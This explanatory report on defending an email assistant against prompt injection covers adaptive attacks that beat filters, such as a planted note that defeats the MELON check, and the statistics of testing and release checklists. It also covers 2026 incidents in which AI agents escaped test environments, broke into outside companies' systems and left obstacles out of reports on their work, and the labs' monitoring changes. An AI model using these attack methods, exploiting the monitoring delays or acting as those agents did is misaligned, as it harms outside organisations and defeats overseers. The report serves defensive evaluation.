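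- Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

MELON, one of the hidden checks, shows how an attack can be adapted to a defence. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the planted text, because the user's request is gone. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it works. Given a full description of the defence, the search soon found a way around it, which was to add a note saying that any system merely summarising the text should ignore the instructions. The second run then no longer repeated the tool calls, and the success rate rose to 95%.

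On a subset of the tests the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

The attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. Against the filters, for instance, they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The success rates therefore don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. But a patient attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it, and none of the 12 defences gave much reason to think he would fail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

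Training on a fixed collection of attacks worked poorly, and the researchers cite earlier work on image recognition in which only training against freshly optimised attacks gave meaningful protection. This evidence favours OpenAI's loop, where the attacker keeps learning, over simply training on last year's injections.

### What researchers found in 2026

Ruan and colleagues' self-repairing defence cut the success rate of fixed direct injections by roughly four-fifths, but when the attacker kept refining the prompt, it cut the rate by only about a quarter, from 36.1% to 26.5%. With the best handcrafted defence, that rate was 30.1%. The self-repairing defence did better against attacks spread over several innocent-looking requests, cutting their success rate from 30.9% to 12.1%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that,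 averaged over several defences on one small model, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

Other researchers have published defences that they say survive adaptive attacks, but some tested them much more rigorously than others. *MINE* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 4.76% on one set of documents and 23.20% on a version with longer documents, but it used only one adaptive attack, which the defence's own designers devised. *AttriGuard* (2026) has a stronger test, using an adapted version of Nasr and colleagues' attacker. The attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time on both models tested, and raising its budget from 200 to 500 queries made no difference. In *CoER* (2026), the researchers trained an attacker and a defender together, then froze the defender and kept training the attacker, which still had little success.

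A weak attacker can make any defence look good. More researchers should follow the example of *RAISED* (2026), which tried an adaptive attack on its own defence, found that the attack never got enough feedback to improve, and did not count this as evidence of robustness.

Defences outside the model matter most for the email assistant, since its revised threat model relies on limits in the harness. Nasr and colleagues didn't test any such defences. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every tool call against explicit rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the researchers used one hand-written attack template on a small, weak model, and they claim only that the result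 is consistent with such rules being harder to beat.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A check like this is easiest to write when the developers know exactly which string must not leak. A price list that the model can paraphrase, or hide in a web address, would be harder to catch.

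Models have improved as well. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, but the attackers had not tailored those attacks to the newer models. Teams of AI agents that shared notes and a table of the best attempts so far still found injections that worked on every model the researchers tested. More capable attacking agents had more success against every model. The researchers had switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, and the planted goals were harmless, so the results measure how readily models follow injected instructions more than how much damage an attack could do.

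The email assistant's team can't easily copy this work. Most researchers keep their attack code private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one adaptive attacker from public code, and it had very little success even against older models. A small team would probably do better to give a few inventive people the full threat model and a week to break the assistant.

### How much a clean test run proves

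Suppose the team runs 300 attacks on the new version and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An attack that fails in all 300 trials could still have a success rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this approximate figure.

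One per cent is a lot when attempts are cheap. An attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who emails each of the company's 4,000 employees can expect about 40 successes if they all ask for a summary. To lower the upper bound on that rate to 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 trials with no successful attacks.

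The same arithmetic applies to regression tests. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so if an injection works one time in ten, a single test run will miss it 90% of the time. The team would have to run the test 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the injection succeed at least once.

The weakest assumption here is that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 20 wordings run 15 times each, and each wording nearly always works or nearly always fails, the team has learned about as much as it would from 20 independent trials, and the bound is about 14%. The team therefore learns more by adding wordings and channels than by repeating the same ones.

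Dependence can also make repeated attacks less effective than the formula predicts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive injections in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% and 99%. Some targets presumably resisted nearly everything, while others gave way quickly. (That the last figure matches the 63% above is a coincidence, since there the rate per attempt was 1%.)

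An even bigger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Spotlighting's 1% may have been an accurate estimate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but attackers can use others. No number of extra trials with those fixed attacks would have revealed the 95%.

For the most serious harms, the team can avoid part of this problem by testing the harness without the model. The team assumes that an injection has succeeded, sends the harness the tool call the attacker would want, and checks that a message to a new address is saved as a draft instead of being sent. If the rule is ordinary code, the same call should give the same result every time, however the email is worded. But these tests cover only the exits on the team's list.

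## What a release checklist asks for and who can override it

The assistant's team has tests for its new defences, but nobody has to look at the results before launch yet. A well-written item on the release checklist can change that. A hurried version might read "We have addressed prompt injection: yes or no." A developer could honestly tick "yes" after adding a line to the assistant's instructions that warns it about suspicious emails, which is roughly the defence that failed for Goodside in 2022.

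### The parts of an item

A usable checklist item has a claim, evidence for it, a threshold the evidence must reach, an owner, an expiry date and a rule for exceptions, though an item with all six can still be too vague to be useful.

| Part | Vague version | The assistant's item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant is safe from prompt injection | Once the context contains text that an outsider may have written, the assistant can't send anything to an address the user has never written to. It can only save a draft |
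| Evidence | Security testing is complete | Logs of three tests on the version due for release: (1) direct calls to every tool that can send, with the model taken out; (2) the 25 attack cases that try to send out the price list, 30 runs each; (3) 200 harmless tasks |
| Threshold | No major problems | (1) Every call ends as a draft. (2) Nothing leaves in 750 runs. (3) The assistant completes at least 190 tasks |
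| Owner | The product team | A named engineer produces the evidence. The head of security, also by name, decides whether it is enough |
| Expiry | None | 90 days, or sooner if the model, tools or harness change or somebody reports a new entry point |
| Exceptions | At management's discretion | Only the director who answers for the company's files can grant one, in writing, for up to 30 days |

The claim is deliberately narrow. For example, it doesn't cover the false bank account, which needs its own item with a threshold above zero because the main defence there is a filter that sometimes fails. Several narrow items take longer to read than one broad one, but a test can disprove each of them.

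Test 1 checks the rule itself, test 2 looks for exits that nobody listed, and test 3 guards against excessive caution.

The team should write down its thresholds before it sees any results, because afterwards almost any score can look acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that scores on Anthropic's tests of biological and cyber capabilities rise with each model, that Anthropic decides they don't yet matter, and that he can't tell what score would have been high enough.

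Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research, and thezvi cites an estimate of a 1.88-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argues that nobody could use this estimate to rule out a factor of 2. He says Anthropic acknowledged a day after releasing the model that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. A checklist item should therefore specify whether the estimate or the whole interval has to clear the threshold.

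The checklist item names two people because the engineer who wrote the rule would like it to pass. Microsoft separated the roles in its Final Security Review for the same reason.

The expiry date matters most for tests 2 and 3. If the supplier replaces the model ten days after launch, the results of those tests no longer apply to the current product. The result of test 1 remains valid until the tools or the harness change, because that test doesn't use the model.

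### A separate check for each layer

The item above covers one defence, and a product with several needs an item for each. Google's assistant, Gemini, is a good example because it can browse websites, run code and work across a user's files. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, which Google published in November 2026, follows a single request through Gemini's defences. A user asks why last month's electric bill was $389, and Gemini has to look through the utility's website and old bills in the user's email.

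Suppose one of those emails hides an instruction to send details from the inbox to an outside link. Gemini works on an isolated machine, but that doesn't help here because the user has let it read the inbox. Classifiers scan the email before the planning model reads it, and further checks run as the model reads. Google accepts that no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses Gemini can open or pass data to.

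Google doesn't publish a release condition for each layer, but its description suggests some:

| Layer | What it does | What can get past it | A check of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated computing | Runs the browser and code in a virtual machine that the hardware separates from others | An instruction in an email that Gemini may read | Run hostile code inside and look for effects outside |
| Injection detection | Scans pages, emails and files, with further checks in the model | An injection that reads like ordinary text | Count misses and false alarms on the attack cases and harmless mail |
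| Outbound link rules | Restrict where Gemini can send requests | Data sent through an approved service that forwards it | Try forbidden addresses, and examine every approved service |
| Vetting of code | Checks commands, scripts and file edits, first by fixed rules and then, in doubtful cases, with a language model | A harmful job split into innocent-looking steps | Try dangerous commands whole and in pieces |
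| Confirmation | Compares each action on a website or outside tool with the user's request and the steps so far, and asks before risky ones | A user who approves without reading | Count risky actions that ran without a question, and questions per day |

The confirmation layer works even when the user has told Gemini to "always allow" a tool. This is sensible, since people grant such permissions to avoid being asked again. Gemini also hands control of the browser to the user at sign-in pages.

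Before launch, Google's red teams attacked the whole system. They planted injections in documents, emails and web pages, and tried to make Gemini leak data, skip confirmations, reveal its instructions or misuse the isolated machine. Engineers turn the findings into automated tests that run continuously. Tests of the whole system are necessary because an attack may exploit a gap between two layers, but they may not reveal that a layer has stopped working. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten, independently of each other, so together they miss one in a thousand. If an update accidentally disables one layer, the other two miss one in a hundred, and a test with 100 attacks would have about a 37% chance of finding nothing. A test of the disabled layer alone would fail immediately. Real layers are also less independent, since the same wording may fool both the language model that proposes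 commands and the one that judges them.

Fixed rules and classifiers should also have different thresholds. A fixed rule about links either works or has a bug, so the threshold can be zero failures. A classifier will always miss something, so its checklist item needs maximum rates for misses and false alarms. Google publishes no rates for its layers in this account, so outsiders can't tell how much protection each one adds.

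The email assistant runs no code, so its checklist can omit that item, but it needs separate items for the assistant's filter, its plain-text answers and the rule that turns messages into drafts.

### Prompt injection in system cards

The assistant's team rents its model, and much of the team's evidence about the model comes from its system card, where the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Journalists and vendors have picked out many of the prompt injection figures. VentureBeat and The Decoder report Anthropic's, while TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and the security vendor NeuralTrust report OpenAI's. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives Google's.

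| Model | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model of February 2026 | Agent using a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% of attacks succeed | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
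| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks through connectors and through function calls | Robustness scores of 1.000 and 0.910 | NeuralTrust |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.7% | Help Net Security |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The same | 0% | Help Net Security |

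It would be a mistake to rank the companies by the third column. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied tests for both Anthropic and Google, so those rows look comparable. But Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate after 15 attempts, and Google's 0.7% for Argon comes without a number of attempts. If 0.7% is the rate for one attempt, and attempts are independent, then 15 attempts would succeed

1 − 0.993^15 ≈ 10%

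of the time, and Argon would be five times as easy to fool as Opus 5. If 0.7% is also the rate after 15 attempts, Argon would be about three times as hard to fool.

The choice of attacker matters at least as much. OpenAI had human red-teamers and GPT-Red, its automated attacker, attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%. GPT-Red also wrote the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 0.05% is more impressive than it would be against a weak attacker. But if OpenAI trained Sol against GPT-Red, as it trained the Atlas agent against an automated attacker, that practice may explain part of the result.

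Strangers who email the assistant's users can't type into the chat. TechRepublic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content. If a robustness score is the share of attacks that fail, the 0.910 for function calls means about one attack in eleven succeeded. A team that builds its own tools would normally use function calls, so this is probably the most relevant OpenAI figure in the table for the email assistant.

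Test results also depend heavily on whether safeguards were on, as the figures for Anthropic's February model show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests run without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. Those tests are useful to a customer with its own harness, who may not get those safeguards. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills apply to a special access tier, not the default configuration. A customer has to check that the tested configuration matches the one it will buy.

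Developers often summarise progress by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but also found the new model more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a better model may still fail to meet the customer's threshold.

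The choice of earlier model can also make the new one look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi praises Argon's resistance to prompt injection but objects that Google compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. He also quotes the model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers who don't know the thresholds learn only that Google considered the results good enough to launch.

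A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI also saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model might recognise a staged email and resist it, but still obey a real one. This would weaken test 2 of the assistant's item but not test 1.

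System cards can help the team shortlist models. To choose between them, the team should run its own 25 cases on each model in its own harness, with the same number of attempts.

The team could also follow the structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which presents the company's case about misaligned models as numbered claims with a list of limitations. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the assistant's checklist needs a similar one because every other item depends on the threat model being sufficient. As evidence, an engineer could show that the threat model includes every tool and approved domain in the release version.

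### When the assistant misses a threshold

A week before the new version is due, test 1 fails. When the assistant creates a calendar event and adds a guest the user has never written to, the invitation goes out at once with any text the assistant put in it. The developers had applied the draft rule to emails and had not thought of an invitation as a message.

The company could delay the release until the rule covers invitations. OpenAI went further in autumn 2026 by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Its successor, GPT-6.2, came out in November. As thezvi notes, OpenAI reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit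 known obstacles from accounts of their work. Skipping a version evidently didn't fully fix how the models report their work, and because OpenAI hasn't published its bar, outsiders can't tell how the newer models met it.

Delaying a release can be unsafe. The assistant's new version fixes the flaw that let the price list be stolen, and employees will keep using the old version until the new one comes out. A team that delays a security fix should restrict the old version in the meantime, for instance by switching off its ability to send.

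Narrowing the assistant's permissions is often quicker. The team can remove its ability to invite people outside the company, rerun the tests and launch on time. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after it found they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it limited the version that refuses fewer cyber requests to a smaller group. Anthropic blocks risky cyber and biology requests to Fable 5.2 and has an older model answer instead.

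Such restrictions can hinder honest users. In Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese admits that the extra measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably prevented no harm.

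Developers can also limit a release to certain users. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders and, within about two weeks, opened it to paying developers and Ultra subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview for a few trusted partners, which the US government had requested.

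Choosing users carefully does less against indirect prompt injection than against the danger that a user will misuse a powerful model. If the company gives the assistant to 50 employees instead of 4,000, there are fewer possible victims, but a stranger can still email any of the 50, so each is as exposed as before. The company should therefore pick people whose inboxes contain little worth stealing, and decide in advance what evidence would justify adding more users.

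The last choice is to launch with the flaw and have someone sign for the residual risk. The item assigns this decision to the director who answers for the company's files, because the product manager has a launch date to meet and the head of security would be accepting a loss that falls mostly on others. The director should sign a sentence that describes the harm, because "Exception to item 14 approved" is much easier to sign and to regret. The sentence could read: "For the next 30 days, a stranger who emails an employee may be able to obtain other messages from that employee's inbox through a calendar invitation."

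In this case the director should refuse, because removing outside invitations has few drawbacks. It is more reasonable to accept the risk of the false bank account, since no available defence is reliable and the assistant can't pay anyone. Exceptions also need to expire. If the director renews the same one three times, the company has in effect lowered its threshold and should say so in the checklist item.

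### Microsoft's case against checklists

When Microsoft described in February 2026 how it was extending its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to AI, it called the SDL "a way of working, not a checklist". It argues that a security policy fails against real threats when people tick off its requirements mechanically. Microsoft thinks AI makes this worse because the same system can behave differently from run to run, and products vary so much that one requirement rarely fits them all. Models and tools also change faster than traditional reviews can keep up with, and nobody has decades of tested practice to draw on.

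Microsoft therefore wants security staff and engineers to write requirements together, test defences in real workloads and revise them quickly. Its guidance is meant to show what good work looks like and explain how each defence reduces risk, so that engineers can adapt it. Automation and templates handle some routine work. The programme covers AI threat modelling, better monitoring, protection of AI memory, agents' identities and permissions, model publishing, and safe shutdown.

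This is a plausible account of how checklists fail, and the vague item above is an example. But Microsoft gives no figures showing that its approach produces safer products than a good checklist.

Defenders of checklists can reply that people leave out steps they know well, especially near a deadline. An engineer who knows that an approved service can leak data can still forget to check one domain on a long list. An item that required someone to examine every approved domain before each release might have caught the Bing service that SearchLeak used to get data out of Copilot.

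Microsoft also still uses lists. Its security manager Tony Rice says that the SDL "isn't just about ticking boxes", which implies that ticking boxes is part of it. Microsoft combines automated controls with human reviews. It advises other organisations to focus human reviews on their most critical systems and to keep a complete inventory of their development assets, because automated checks depend on knowing what to check.

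The dispute depends partly on whether people more often skip a known step or complete it without thinking. Surgery provides some evidence. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of these checklists. Deaths there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant.

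The first result suggests that checklists can prevent dangerous omissions, and the second suggests that requiring them may achieve little. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes could explain the gains in the first. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate than those in the first study, so they had less room to improve. Operations resemble each other far more than AI products do, so a surgical checklist should go out of date more slowly than an AI release checklist.

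The assistant's item answers part of Microsoft's objection, since an engineer can't honestly attach the log of 750 runs without having run them. But it doesn't address attacks that no item mentions. The team could add an item that requires two people who didn't build the assistant to spend a day before each launch trying attacks the checklist doesn't cover, and to write down what they tried.

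## How laboratories changed their requirements after their own agents attacked others

The company runs the assistant's checklist just before launch, because until then only its own testers use the new version. AI laboratories used to schedule most of their safety reviews the same way. But in the summer of 2026, models still being tested attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

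### The July incidents

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had also broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's test environments had also failed to contain its agents. On 30 July, the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports six affected runs among the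 141,006 reviewed.

### A model under test as the adversary

When nccdavid advised designers to treat a language model as a potential threat actor, the main worry was that an outsider might use text to take control of it. In July, however, the models were working on tasks that their own developers or testers had set. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

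Anthropic says the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that treats every target as part of an exercise may attack a real company without intending to harm it, but the attack does the company just as much harm.

The threat model has to record how the model under test, as an adversary, differs from a stranger with an email account. The model starts inside the laboratory's network, so the trust boundary has to protect the internet from the laboratory, and the list of assets has to include other people's systems. Nobody knows exactly what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. But the developer has options it would not have with a stranger: it can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it and cut off its computing power.

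### The assumption that failed

The laboratories had assumed that even a dangerous model couldn't hurt anyone outside a sealed test environment. Under that assumption, most of the safety review could wait until launch.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model with Critical capability also needed them during development.

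OpenAI had evidently seen that the assumption might fail for the most dangerous models, but its rule worked only if the company knew how capable a model was. Developers find that out by running the model on hard tasks, which puts outsiders at risk. On 7 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

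If a test can harm outsiders, the first review has to happen before the first risky run, which may be months before launch. Testing the email assistant could also harm outsiders. Its team first runs the 100 attack cases on the old version, hoping that many succeed. In 25 of those cases, the planted email is designed to forward itself to every contact. If the test mailbox is a copy of a real one, each success in those cases would send the attack to real customers. The team therefore needs a test mail server that delivers nothing outside the company, and has to check that server before the first run.

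Some tests need a live internet connection, so testers can't seal the environment and have to restrict or watch what the model does with the connection. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

### OpenAI's changes, August to December

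Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also started to isolate risky work more strictly, so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet.

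It had also extended its monitoring. Before July this concentrated on the work that OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models of Sol's capability or higher, and it works like this:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token.
2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
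3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run.

The last step is well designed, because staff who are unsure have to stop. But the two periods together give a model up to an hour.

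OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the work of running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training), and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything the machine does. If monitored inference takes 60 of every 100 units of computing, the monitoring costs

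0.20 × 60 = 12 units.

OpenAI also mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. It does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, though it had published several pieces that might go into one.

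On 20 September, containment failed again when a model in training got past the network isolation and reached the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match those industries' rigour.

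Some of the guidelines concern who can stop a run. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations that OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should now review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of a run should hold them accountable for its safety, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Persuading several reviewers who each hold a veto is harder than persuading a single decision-maker, although some of these reviewers also lead the research that a veto would delay.

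The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also lists technical measures, such as storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld from the public, was another model that might exceed its authorised scope. But OpenAI could still have run it internally, so a launch condition like this would not have protected Hugging Face.

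OpenAI next changed its research systems. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the change to 1 October, when training resumed. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each request a research job makes to a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the service can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that if the service fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual experiments. Deciding to stop a job can still take an hour.

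OpenAI also said every research job involving an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Six weeks earlier, it had said only that developers should require such documentation. Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the approval is.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use inside the company and another before it goes to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, and models train without live internet access. Containment helps less once employees start using the model, because they can give it access to the internet and the company's chat system and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, limits in the surrounding system and live monitoring.

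On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed levels of capability. Their proposal would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity without giving the model any tools, which would avoid some of the danger of testing. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

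### Anthropic's changes

In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it was resuming cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It had paused external evaluations for several weeks and internal ones briefly. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

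CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes Anthropic's main technical change, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August rules let a suspicious run continue while staff investigate. Anthropic's classifier should therefore limit the damage sooner, but its false alarms will also end legitimate tests more often.

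Anthropic's three July incidents all took place in an outside company's environment, so Anthropic also changed its terms for testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testers must monitor continuously and check whether each task is possible. Checking the task is sensible because a model inclined to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task may look for targets elsewhere if the task is impossible. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that testers must also verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

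Several outlets reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. eSecurity Planet adds that the move was temporary, also covered reliability and privacy, and took place during an earlier companywide push. The move shows that Anthropic increased its security work in 2026, but it is weak evidence that the company was responding to what happened in July.

The reasons for a later delay are also unclear. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the release of a new model and limited employees' use of it because, without better safeguards, it was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, says the six-week delay applies to the first stage of training for new models and that Anthropic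 made the decision independently of any incident. The two outlets may be describing different delays, since Amodei mentions more than one.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from the companies that made them.

| Change | What the company says it has done | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | It covers all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations | Apollo Research has begun an assessment |
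| OpenAI's safety cases | Every research job with an agent needs an approved one | Outside assessments will complement them |
| OpenAI's training without internet access | In force since October | No published check |
| OpenAI's rewritten framework | Still promised | Nothing to check yet |
| Anthropic's safer cyber tests | Tests have resumed under new rules | The evaluation organisation METR agreed to investigate the July incidents |

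METR also published an independent review of OpenAI's July incident. Reviews like this can show what went wrong, but they don't test whether the new requirements work.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful regression test, and the margin is large enough that an hour's delay wouldn't have mattered. But OpenAI built the system knowing about the July attack, so the replay is little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of attack.

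The September escape is better evidence because nobody had staged it. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. It is still one case, and OpenAI's account would not include an escape that the monitoring missed.

In November OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access as "embedded assessors". thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test claims, for example that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards. They will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

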